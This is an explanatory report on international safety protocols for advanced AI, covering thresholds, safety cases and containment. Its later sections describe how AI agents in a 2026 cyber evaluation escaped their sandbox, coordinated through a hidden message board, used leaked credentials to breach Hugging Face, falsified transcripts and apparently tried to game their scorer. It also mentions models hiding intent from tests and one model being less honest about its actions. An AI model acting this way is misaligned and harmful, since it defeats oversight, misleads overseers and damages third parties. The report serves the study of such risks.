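# International Safety Protocols for Developing and Deploying Advanced AI

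## What the protocols are and why national rules may not be enough

International safety protocols for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are shared procedures that developers in different countries would follow when training, testing and releasing their most capable systems, to lower the chance of accidents and misuse. Many large developers already write their own procedures, and most such efforts are voluntary. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Supporters of common procedures argue that they are needed because no country can protect itself by regulating only the developers within its borders.

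Advanced AI means highly capable, general-purpose systems, including the most capable ones today. A general-purpose system handles many kinds of task. One language model, for example, can draft a contract, write computer code and answer questions about chemistry. Its developer therefore cannot list in advance everything that could go wrong, whereas the maker of a lawnmower nearly can.

An accident is harm that nobody intended. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of an Australian mayor who considered suing for defamation after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. Accidents also happen during testing. In July 2026, the US developer Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations.

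Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes using an AI system, as when a blackmailer generates fake intimate pictures of a victim. Bengio and colleagues find that such crimes are well documented, though systematic data on how common they are remain scarce. Making a system more reliable reduces accidents, but it also makes the system more useful to a blackmailer, so preventing misuse requires developers to restrict what people can do with it. Some effects of AI, such as job losses across an economy, are neither accidents nor misuse, and safety protocols do little about them.

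A protocol is a written procedure that states what a developer must do, when, and what follows from the result.

### The four kinds of protocol

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes spreading such protocols internationally. Its eleven authors included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the companies that would have to follow the protocols. The paper is mainly about institutions and covers the protocols in one footnote with four entries.

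During training, the developer would use methods that restrict dangerous capabilities and make the system more reliable. For example, it might remove instructions for making pathogens from the training data. The developer would also assess, before training or deployment, how prone the system is to cause harm. It has to rely on forecasts before training but can test the model itself before deployment.

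At deployment, the developer would secure the system against misuse and against theft of its parameters, the learned numbers that make up the model. A thief who copies them can run the model on their own machines, without the developer's filters and account checks. After release, the developer would monitor the system to find and respond to risks nobody foresaw.

Monitoring requires a developer who can still see how people use the model and can change or withdraw it. Developers can do this when customers reach the model over the internet, but not when the model has been stolen or is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter its parameters. Ho and colleagues also list activities without stating what test result would oblige a developer to stop, or who would judge that result. Their protocols therefore lack the last part of the definition above, which is what follows from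 the result.

### The argument from cross-border harm

The argument for adopting safety protocols internationally is that people in one country use AI systems built by companies in another, and that the effects of accidents and misuse cross borders. A state that regulates only its own developers therefore remains exposed to what developers elsewhere build, and Ho and colleagues conclude that its rules may be ineffective even inside its own territory.

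The point about access is easier to answer. Tran imagines a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical advice chatbot on an open model from a US company. If the chatbot gives out false information, the state can pursue the local firm relatively easily, while the American company's responsibility is legally unsettled. But a state can also set conditions for foreign companies that want to sell to its residents. In the simplest model in Lancieri's *AI regulation*, a government regulates conduct on its own territory, and companies either adapt their products or turn to regulatory arbitrage, which means exploiting the differences between jurisdictions. The government can then tolerate some evasion or extend its rules across borders. A government with a large market may be able to extend its rules without an international protocol, but a small country has less to bargain with.

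Controlling access to its own market does not protect a country from harm caused by AI models used elsewhere. Suppose that an attacker in Country A uses a model from Country B to shut down hospitals in Country C. Even if Country C had banned the model, the ban would not prevent the attack, because neither the attacker nor the developer needs Country C's permission. Ho and colleagues raise dangers of this sort, such as cyberweapons that threaten critical infrastructure and scientific capabilities that malicious people could turn into weapons for use anywhere. Against these dangers, a state depends on precautions taken by developers abroad, but those developers' governments may be reluctant to require them while competing for a lead in AI.

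Legal action after harm has occurred is difficult too. The Australian mayor's claim never went ahead, but Tran points out that it raised questions about which courts had jurisdiction and which country's law applied. For misuse, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends standard procedures for sharing information, investigating jointly and collecting evidence, based on the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. Better police cooperation would help catch the attacker in Country A and might deter the next one, but it would not make the model harder to misuse.

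### Three means of spreading the protocols

Ho and colleagues would start by building expert consensus on the risks and how to reduce them. Experts disagree widely about advanced AI, and some dangers may require action before they cause harm. An assessment that scientists from many countries accept could give governments a shared reason to act.

Norms and standards would turn that reason into expected conduct. If an international body wrote them, national regulators would not each have to work out which procedures are necessary. States and developers that had not adopted the procedures would come under pressure to do so, and later negotiations on an international framework would start from common ground. Many governments would still lack the staff and skills to apply a standard, so the third means is helping them set up and maintain national regulatory systems. The International Civil Aviation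 Organization, the United Nations body for air transport, does similar work.

The paper proposing this scheme also raises doubts about it. International standard-setting is slow, while AI develops quickly. States may see little reason to take part. Standard-setters would also have to decide which systems the rules cover, which is difficult because a model that was at the frontier a year ago is now outdated and widely available.

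A smaller group of states could move faster, but with less legitimacy. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares several possible groups. The signatories of the Seoul Declaration, from the 2024 AI summit in South Korea, rate high on responsiveness and expertise but low on legitimacy. A group that also includes China rates medium on both responsiveness and legitimacy. The like-minded Seoul signatories would suit standards that depend on appetite for risk, such as safety thresholds, while the group with China would suit baseline procedures that build mutual trust, such as incident response plans.

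### What national law can handle alone

Much of AI policy does not need international protocols. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, favours a far-reaching treaty but accepts that states can manage many AI issues locally or nationally. It places risks on a scale from harm to individuals to harm to the whole world. Deaths from self-driving cars are towards the individual end, while weaponisation and the loss of human control over a system far more capable than people are at the global end.

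Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, apply a finer test. They ask of each policy area whether harm spills across borders, whether companies can escape strict rules through regulatory arbitrage, whether some states lack the capacity to govern the matter themselves, and whether rules and systems in different countries have to fit together. They examined nine areas and found strong benefits from international governance in five:

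- model evaluations
- incident monitoring
- risk management protocols
- oversight of the companies that supply computing power
- content provenance, meaning records of where a picture or text came from

*What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, co-published by the Centre for Future Generations, recommends national governance or less international involvement for data privacy, records of training data sources, chip distribution and bias reduction, where the benefits of international governance were lower or mixed. Bias is perhaps the clearest example, because an employer that screens out applicants with a biased system is usually subject to the courts where those applicants live.

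Evaluations, incident monitoring and risk management are close to what the 2023 proposal contains, so the result supports it. That support is limited because the four factors describe why states might cooperate and do not measure whether shared rules reduce harm. Agreement among these sources is also weak confirmation because some of the same people worked on them. Robert Trager co-wrote both the 2023 proposal and the paper by Dennis and colleagues, and Stephen Clare worked on that paper, the Canadian treaty proposal and the *International AI Safety Report*.

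*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a paper from the United States, objects more bluntly that there is currently no path to a robust global regime and that American effort should go into domestic governance. It argues that private governance bodies operate across borders more readily than governments do, and that a country with working rules of its own will be better placed to cooperate if the chance comes. This is a serious argument about feasibility, but it doesn't address the risk to the hospitals in Country C, which remain exposed whether or not an international agreement is possible.

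Shared rules need not be uniform. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the more modest demand that states attend to the gaps left by cross-border development and use. Ho and colleagues also qualify their own proposal, writing that an international organisation may be valuable if the risks are global in scope and unilateral technical defences are not sufficient. A country that could protect its hospitals' computers from attack well enough would have much less need to worry about how foreign developers test their models. The case for shared protocols is therefore strongest for severe harms that can start anywhere and that the affected country cannot block with its own defences.

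### Norms, standards, laws and treaties

The same safety procedure can be a norm, a standard or a law, and its legal weight differs in each case. One example is a requirement that developers test a model for dangerous abilities before release. As a norm, it is a shared expectation, written or unwritten, of how developers should behave, and a developer who ignores it risks little more than criticism. As a standard, it is a published specification of exactly which abilities to test and what to record, so outsiders can check compliance. As a law, it binds everyone within a state's jurisdiction, and the state can punish a breach.

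*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) starts from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law. A treaty governs the conduct of the states that join it, so a treaty duty to test models normally binds a company only when its government writes that duty into domestic law. That law may leave the technical detail to a standard. Norms and standards can also spread without a treaty or domestic law, which makes them quicker to adopt but easier to abandon. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that many existing initiatives consist of voluntary commitments or broad principles.

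### "Protocol" as a supplement to a treaty

The 2023 proposal uses "protocols" to mean procedures for developers, but in treaty law a protocol is a contract between states. Villalobos and Maas define a framework convention as a treaty that begins with loosely specified obligations and leaves the specifics to later agreements. Those later agreements are the protocols, and in most cases only members of the convention can join them.

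Cass-Beggs and colleagues want a framework convention of this type for AI. The convention would state shared objectives and set up a conference of the member states. Separate protocols would then deal with particular subjects, and an early one, the Protocol on AI Safety, would sort systems into four tiers by their risk to global public safety:

| Assessed risk | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No common restrictions; each state regulates as it sees fit |
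| Manageable | Developers and users need a licence, which national authorities can issue under global standards |
| Tolerable | Only an international joint laboratory may develop and run the system |
| Unacceptable | Nobody may develop the system until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist |

Both kinds of protocol apply at the "manageable" tier. The treaty protocol would oblige states to license developers, and the licence could require procedures such as third-party safety evaluations and security against theft of the model. The institutions would be a council to take political decisions, including where to set the thresholds; a scientific commission to assess the risks; an agency to set standards and monitor compliance; an adjudicator to settle disputes; and the joint laboratory.

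The protocols depend on placing each system in the right tier. Cass-Beggs and colleagues point to nuclear plants, where the chance of severe core damage typically has to stay below one in 10,000 per year, but concede that methods for assessing an AI system's risk are at an early stage. Where the science is unsettled, they would have regulators use the most conservative estimates within a reasonable range. That is prudent, but it means a disputed forecast could stop every company in the world from pursuing a line of research.

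This proposal is separate from the Council of Europe's existing framework convention on AI, human rights and democracy. Negotiations on the convention began in 2022 and aimed to produce the first binding international treaty on AI, according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026). Villalobos and Maas object that the convention makes exceptions for private actors, national security and activities before deployment. Training and risk assessment happen largely before deployment.

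Protocols to framework conventions have taken very different amounts of time to enter into force. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force eleven years after the United Nations climate convention it supplements, while the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did so four months after its parent convention. To avoid a long delay, Villalobos and Maas propose that an AI convention include specific obligations from the start wherever states already agree. The convention would also name the protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines.

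## Assessing risk before training and before release

Ho and colleagues include risk assessment in their protocols but give no rule for what a developer must do with the result. Developers set such rules in their own policies through capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which stricter measures are required. METR, a US organisation that tests AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Most of these companies set capability thresholds and compare them with the results of evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the company's commitments as "if-then", meaning that if a model exceeds a certain level of ability, the developer should introduce stricter safeguards.

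### From a named harm to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is detailed enough to follow one danger, a biological weapon, through the whole procedure.

OpenAI first decides which harms to assess. It counts only severe ones, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks a danger if there is a plausible path to such a harm, tests can measure the relevant ability, people could not already cause the harm with the tools of 2021, and the damage would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement meet these criteria. Political persuasion does not, and OpenAI now handles it under other policies. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the framework covers only specific, named and measurable dangers, so dangers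 that nobody has thought of are never tested.

OpenAI then writes a threat model, which describes how the harm could come about. Someone making a biological weapon has to form a plan, acquire materials, grow the agent, prepare it in a usable form and release it. OpenAI uses these stages to choose its evaluations. Testers check whether the model gives useful help at each stage, such as troubleshooting failed laboratory work, and whether it can order ingredients online by itself.

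A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it can meaningfully help a novice, someone with basic technical training, make a known biological or chemical threat. No automated test measures this directly, so OpenAI uses substitutes, such as sets of questions, and decides in advance what score on each would suggest that the model has reached the threshold.

During testing, the developer tries to get as much out of the model as an attacker could. OpenAI uses the highest settings, the best supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses. A developer that plans to publish the model's parameters should also retrain the model for the harmful task, since anyone could do so after release.

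The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. It can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper studies, such as laboratory trials. The group also considers how good the tests were, so a high score alone does not determine its decision.

OpenAI's next steps depend on the level. Below High, it can train and release the model without extra measures. At High, it must secure the model during development and have strong safeguards in place before release. If the group finds the safeguards too weak, it can recommend better ones or a more restricted release. At Critical, the higher threshold, which covers unprecedented dangers, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough. The company's leadership decides whether to follow the group's recommendations.

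Before training, a developer can only forecast a model's risks, so most of what developers call assessment before training takes place partway through it. Anthropic's first policy mentioned a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin meant to keep a growing model from passing a threshold unnoticed between tests. According to Anthropic's (2026) history of the policy, the company found a year later that its techniques could not make such predictions with confidence, and it relied on observation and rough estimates instead. OpenAI tests an unfinished version of a model when its forecasts suggest that the model could be dangerous during development.

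### What a safety case adds

An evaluation can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but the developer still has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers became interested in them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to decisions about developing a system as well as releasing it.

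OpenAI's framework lists several arguments that could support the claim that releasing a certain model will not lead to a biological attack. Malicious users may be unable to get dangerous help because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks (tricks for getting around refusals). If some users succeed anyway, monitors may catch them before they do unacceptable harm. Or the developer may give access only to people it has good reason to trust. Each argument needs its own evidence, such as the results of attempted jailbreaks or how long monitors take to catch an offender. A reviewer can then look for the weakest part.

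A safety case also shifts the burden of proof to the developer. Under a threshold alone, the developer acts when tests reveal a danger, so a weak test works in its favour. A developer who must argue that the model is safe gains nothing from a weak test, at least if the reviewer is competent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) moves in this direction. The company now recommends that all frontier developers make "a strong argument" for safety at each threshold, because it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will be decisive. It concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument.

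OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, since each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. By November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI required a model to pass one safety review before moving from research to employee use, and another before release to customers.

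### Different thresholds for the same risk

The table compares OpenAI's thresholds with those in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July 2026. CB-1 and CB-2 are Anthropic's labels for its two chemical and biological thresholds.

| Risk | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | High: meaningful help to a novice, compared with the tools of 2021 | CB-1: significant help to people with a basic technical background |
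| New biological or chemical weapons | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human intervention | CB-2: replaces a world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Cyberattacks | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: attacks well-protected systems in new ways with little or no human guidance | No threshold |
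| Automated AI research | Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Replaces all of the company's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress |

The two companies' thresholds for known weapons are nearly the same. A model that could guide a science graduate through making a known pathogen would cross both.

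OpenAI's and Anthropic's wording differs on new weapons. Suppose a model enables a leading virologist to develop a dangerous new agent but could not replace the virologist on a team that lacked one. Only OpenAI's wording covers this model, so OpenAI would have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards, while Anthropic could continue with its existing protections. Even at CB-2, Anthropic itself plans to extend those protections to more uses and share policy recommendations with governments. It recommends considerably stronger security for the whole industry but does not commit to providing it alone.

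Anthropic's threshold for automated research is easier to reach than OpenAI's, which requires progress to be five times as fast. Anthropic's requires a doubled pace, defined as two years of ordinary progress in one. For example, if effective computing power, which reflects both added hardware and better algorithms, normally grew ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework measures danger by expected harm. A model reaches the critical level for biological and chemical weapons when it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional harm on a severe scale. To apply this definition, the company has to test the model and also estimate who would try to use it and how far they would get.

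The safety chapter of the EU's general-purpose AI code, published in July 2025, lists chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks among the risks that every signatory must assess. Each signatory defines its own risk tiers and explains why a given tier is acceptable, so two companies could both follow the code and still disagree about whether the same model's risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the company's assessment process to the models covered by EU and Californian law. The process mainly covers models released to customers. It covers internally used models for only certain risks, such as a model getting around human oversight.

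In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It sets a yellow line and a red line for each risk. If a model crosses the yellow line, the developer should strengthen safeguards and control who can use it. If it crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development or deployment.

### The 2026 decisions on Astra and Claude

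OpenAI had treated models as High in cyber capability since February 2026, but its Critical threshold first became relevant in August. That month, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the threshold.

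A model is Critical in cyber if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from a general instruction. In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer running the browser. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control of the system.

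Under the framework, OpenAI was to halt further development at this point until it had specified adequate safeguards. Instead, it paused only some frontier training for two weeks, partly in response to a security incident in July, and then continued smaller work under stricter controls. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 3 September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it released GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections and limits on the model's advanced cyber abilities. In November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, it released a second Critical model to a small group of vetted customers.

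The threshold clearly had an effect, since OpenAI delayed a valuable product. But OpenAI had not written down in advance which safeguards would be enough. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out that the framework did not specify the responses to Critical, and OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework after Astra had neared the threshold. A company that sets its standard when a model is nearly finished has a strong reason to choose one the model can meet.

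Astra's cyber abilities would not have crossed a threshold under Anthropic's policy, which has none for cyber risk. But according to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a set of third-party notes on one of Anthropic's assessments, the company kept Claude Mythos Preview from public release because of a separate judgment about cyber risk, which its policy did not require. Astra's developer, whose policy does have a cyber threshold, released its model. The models were different, so the two decisions are not a fair test of the policies, but they suggest that a threshold has more influence on whether a company stops to deliberate than on what it decides.

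The main question about Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic launched in September 2026, concerned biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic decided that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Its policy at CB-1 calls for filters that block dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, and continual testing for jailbreaks. As an example of what a model at this level can do, *CB Threat Models*, from the same set of third-party notes, records an earlier decision that Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1 and could save even experts substantial time. OpenAI would rate such a model High. It would also have to check whether the model enables an expert to develop a new threat. If it did, the model would be Critical at OpenAI while remaining below CB-2 at Anthropic.

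OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because of how the model behaved, not because it had crossed a capability threshold. In an interview quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the company's head of safety systems said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had done. It was also worse about continuing tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools when that could be unsafe. A model can fail tests for these tendencies without being any more capable than the last one.

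### What a clean test result can prove

Suppose that a developer runs a test n times and the model never misbehaves. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A hundred runs without a failure therefore rule out only failure rates above about 3%, and ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs. A model that fails once in a thousand runs would pass a hundred-run test about nine times out of ten, but a million uses under the same conditions after release would produce about a thousand failures.

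In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built tests that tempted a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra, a later model, never did. Astra is evidently much less likely to attack in this situation, but how low a rate the result can establish depends on the number of tests. No attempts in 100 tests would be consistent with a true rate as high as almost 3%, and no attempts in 1,000 with a rate as high as 0.3%.

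Small samples are just as unreliable for measuring ability. If a threshold is success in half of all attempts and a model succeeds in 3 runs out of 10, the 95% interval for its true success rate is roughly 7% to 65%. At a true rate of 7%, three or more successes would occur only about 2.5% of the time, and at 65%, three or fewer would be about as rare. Because the interval includes 50%, the developer cannot tell whether the model has reached the threshold. With 30 successes in 100 runs, the interval narrows to about 21% to 40%, and the developer can conclude that the model is below the threshold.

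The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand repetitions of one prompt provide evidence mainly about that prompt. An attacker will also look for inputs the testers never tried, and the bound does not apply to those.

### Objections to the tests

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in use, and repeating the test does not help because every run measures behaviour under observation. Anthropic gives this problem as one reason why it cannot guarantee that its models will remain free of dangerous tendencies. If a model hides its abilities, OpenAI's framework calls for either methods that overcome the concealment or a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI's September guidelines also call for developers to track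 how often models recognise tests and block further progress above a set level. Tracking is easiest when the model's written reasoning mentions the test. OpenAI acknowledges that a model is harder to monitor when its reasoning omits its intention to cheat, so tracking is least effective for the models of greatest concern.

Test conditions can also differ from use in ordinary ways. Users may find better techniques than the testers did, so OpenAI treats every measurement of ability as a lower bound and reassesses its evaluations as techniques improve. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy, it found that some evaluations had lacked basic methods, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low. Test conditions can also make a model look worse than it would in use.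 For example, the 56% figure for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from tests without the safeguards applied to customers' requests.

Tests become less informative as models improve. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, so the test could not show how much more Astra could do. OpenAI also suspected that material from the test had got into the training data. It built a replacement from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and during that test Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. New tests and expert assessment can keep up for a while, but they cost more and rely more on judgment. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated research. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like, and published a separate report on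 the risk of sabotage by the model. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi agreed with the release but thought that Anthropic's process was breaking down and might not give the right answer for the next generation of models.

The objection that developers set their own thresholds is harder to answer. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record kept by a service that tracks companies' terms, documents a change that Anthropic made in May 2026. The old wording of CB-2 concerned help to moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new wording requires that a model be able to replace a world-leading specialist. A model that greatly helped such a team but could not replace a specialist of that kind could have crossed the old threshold and would not cross the new one. Anthropic called the change a clarification. It took effect two days before the date of Anthropic's *System Card*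 (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, but Anthropic judged that model no more capable than its best existing one, so there is little reason to think the change was made for that model. Claude Opus 5.5 came later, and its "CB-2 not reached" result is based on the new wording.

Developers reasonably reply that thresholds written years ahead will often be wrong and need correcting, but this does not explain why the company that wants to release the model should be the one to correct them. OpenAI has accepted part of this point. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, it called in September 2026 for international standards that define good evidence and set minimum requirements for safeguards. In a later proposal, reported in RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, leading developers would share capability thresholds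 and demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. Common thresholds would make it harder for one company to loosen its own definition of a threshold unnoticed, but a body run by these three could still loosen the definition for all of them.

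## Containing models during training and testing

Testing how dangerous a model is can cause harm. In a cyber evaluation, the developer gives the model tools and a target to attack, often with the customer safeguards switched off to measure its full ability. This makes the model under test more dangerous than the version customers later use. Rules that apply only at release also don't cover models that never reach customers. One such model, a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, was behind most of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

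Training can also reward a model for breaking out. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes a model that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The model got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned the reward, which made such behaviour more likely in later tasks. In one training run behind the Hugging Face prototype, the model probed the systems around it more often as training progressed.

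### What a containment protocol requires

Containment places technical limits on what a model can reach during training and testing, such as networks, accounts and files. Developers usually run the model in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from other systems. The strictest form of network isolation is an air gap, which leaves no connection to outside networks. A looser form lets the model fetch what it needs through an intermediary, such as an internal store of software packages, but a flaw in the intermediary can let the model reach outside networks.

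A protocol should also limit each test run's credentials (the passwords and keys that open accounts) to those it needs, so that a model that escapes can do less damage. The protocol should require logs of the model's actions, stored where the model cannot alter them. In live monitoring, software or staff check these logs during the run, early enough to intervene.

An alert is of little use unless somebody has the authority to stop the run. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive a severe alert should by default pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The protocol also needs conditions for restarting, such as an explanation of what went wrong and approval from someone outside the team that wants the results. Otherwise a team can fix only the fault it has found and resume the run.

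### How the Hugging Face attack unfolded

The attack came from agents, models that use tools and work through tasks on their own. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. Their sandbox had no direct internet connection, but they could install software through an internal package service.

OpenAI had two months of warning. On 8 May, during training, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not reach. It tried to get out through the package service and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note in the service asking for a missing file. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became an improvised message board. On 26 May, agents used the service to reach the internet. At about the same time, an OpenAI team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access.

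In late June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and responders traced the activity to the evaluation, but the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents' heavy use crashed the service on 4 July. Responders discovered the takeover, shut the service down and fixed the flaws they had found. The incident response leaders did not yet understand the significance of the message board, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

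The next day, agents got back on the internet by exploiting a flaw in the package service that its maker had not known about, and set up a new message board. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online, and shared them with the others. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's live systems, ran code on 41 of the units that process its datasets, and downloaded four private collections of source code. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

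OpenAI invited outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI risks, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and read transcripts of the agents' reasoning. They did not check the company's own account, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

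Both reports conclude that the agents were trying to pass the test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has solved, and some of those may be impossible. According to OpenAI, the unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI believes the agents were looking for the answers, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Agents joined the attack even when they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their task.

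Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected.

OpenAI's monitoring raised the decisive alert on 19 July, eleven days after the agents had regained internet access. By then agents were also attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, where they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, restricted network access from the research environment and informed Hugging Face. It disclosed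 the incident publicly on 21 July. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the prototype and the models derived from it, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

### Which requirements failed

OpenAI's isolation of the agents depended on a shared service that they could attack. Security specialists quoted in Origo's *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026) blamed human error, and one said he would expect an isolated test environment to have no physical connection to the internet. A protocol requiring such an air gap would have removed the route the agents took, whereas one requiring only "an isolated environment" would have changed little, because OpenAI thought it had one.

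Credentials were also too broad. Many research runs shared one login to the package service, which let agents in separate tests leave messages for each other. Logging was more reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, but OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive.

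Monitoring worked in June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but no rule required the staff on duty to stop the evaluation. The restart on 7 July was a second missed chance, because OpenAI had fixed the known flaws but had not dealt with agents cooperating across tests. A shared protocol that made stopping the default and required a full explanation before restarting would have supplied what was missing both times.

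OpenAI estimates in hindsight that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The June alert came much earlier than that but did not prevent the attack.

### The other incidents of 2026

*More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (Karadeglija, 2026) lists similar disclosures from three other developers. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) attributes Anthropic's three break-ins to misconfigured evaluations, some of them as early as April. One model also published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Network isolation was the requirement that failed, and a shared protocol could have provided a simple remedy by having developers confirm from inside the sandbox, before each run, that no outside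 system responds.

At Meta, a model accessed the internet on its own and hacked another company. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies as part of a test of its cyber capabilities. Both models reached real targets, so isolation must have been missing or inadequate. An air gap would have prevented the hacks, whatever the exact cause. Too little detail is available to tell whether Meta and Google also missed warnings, as OpenAI did.

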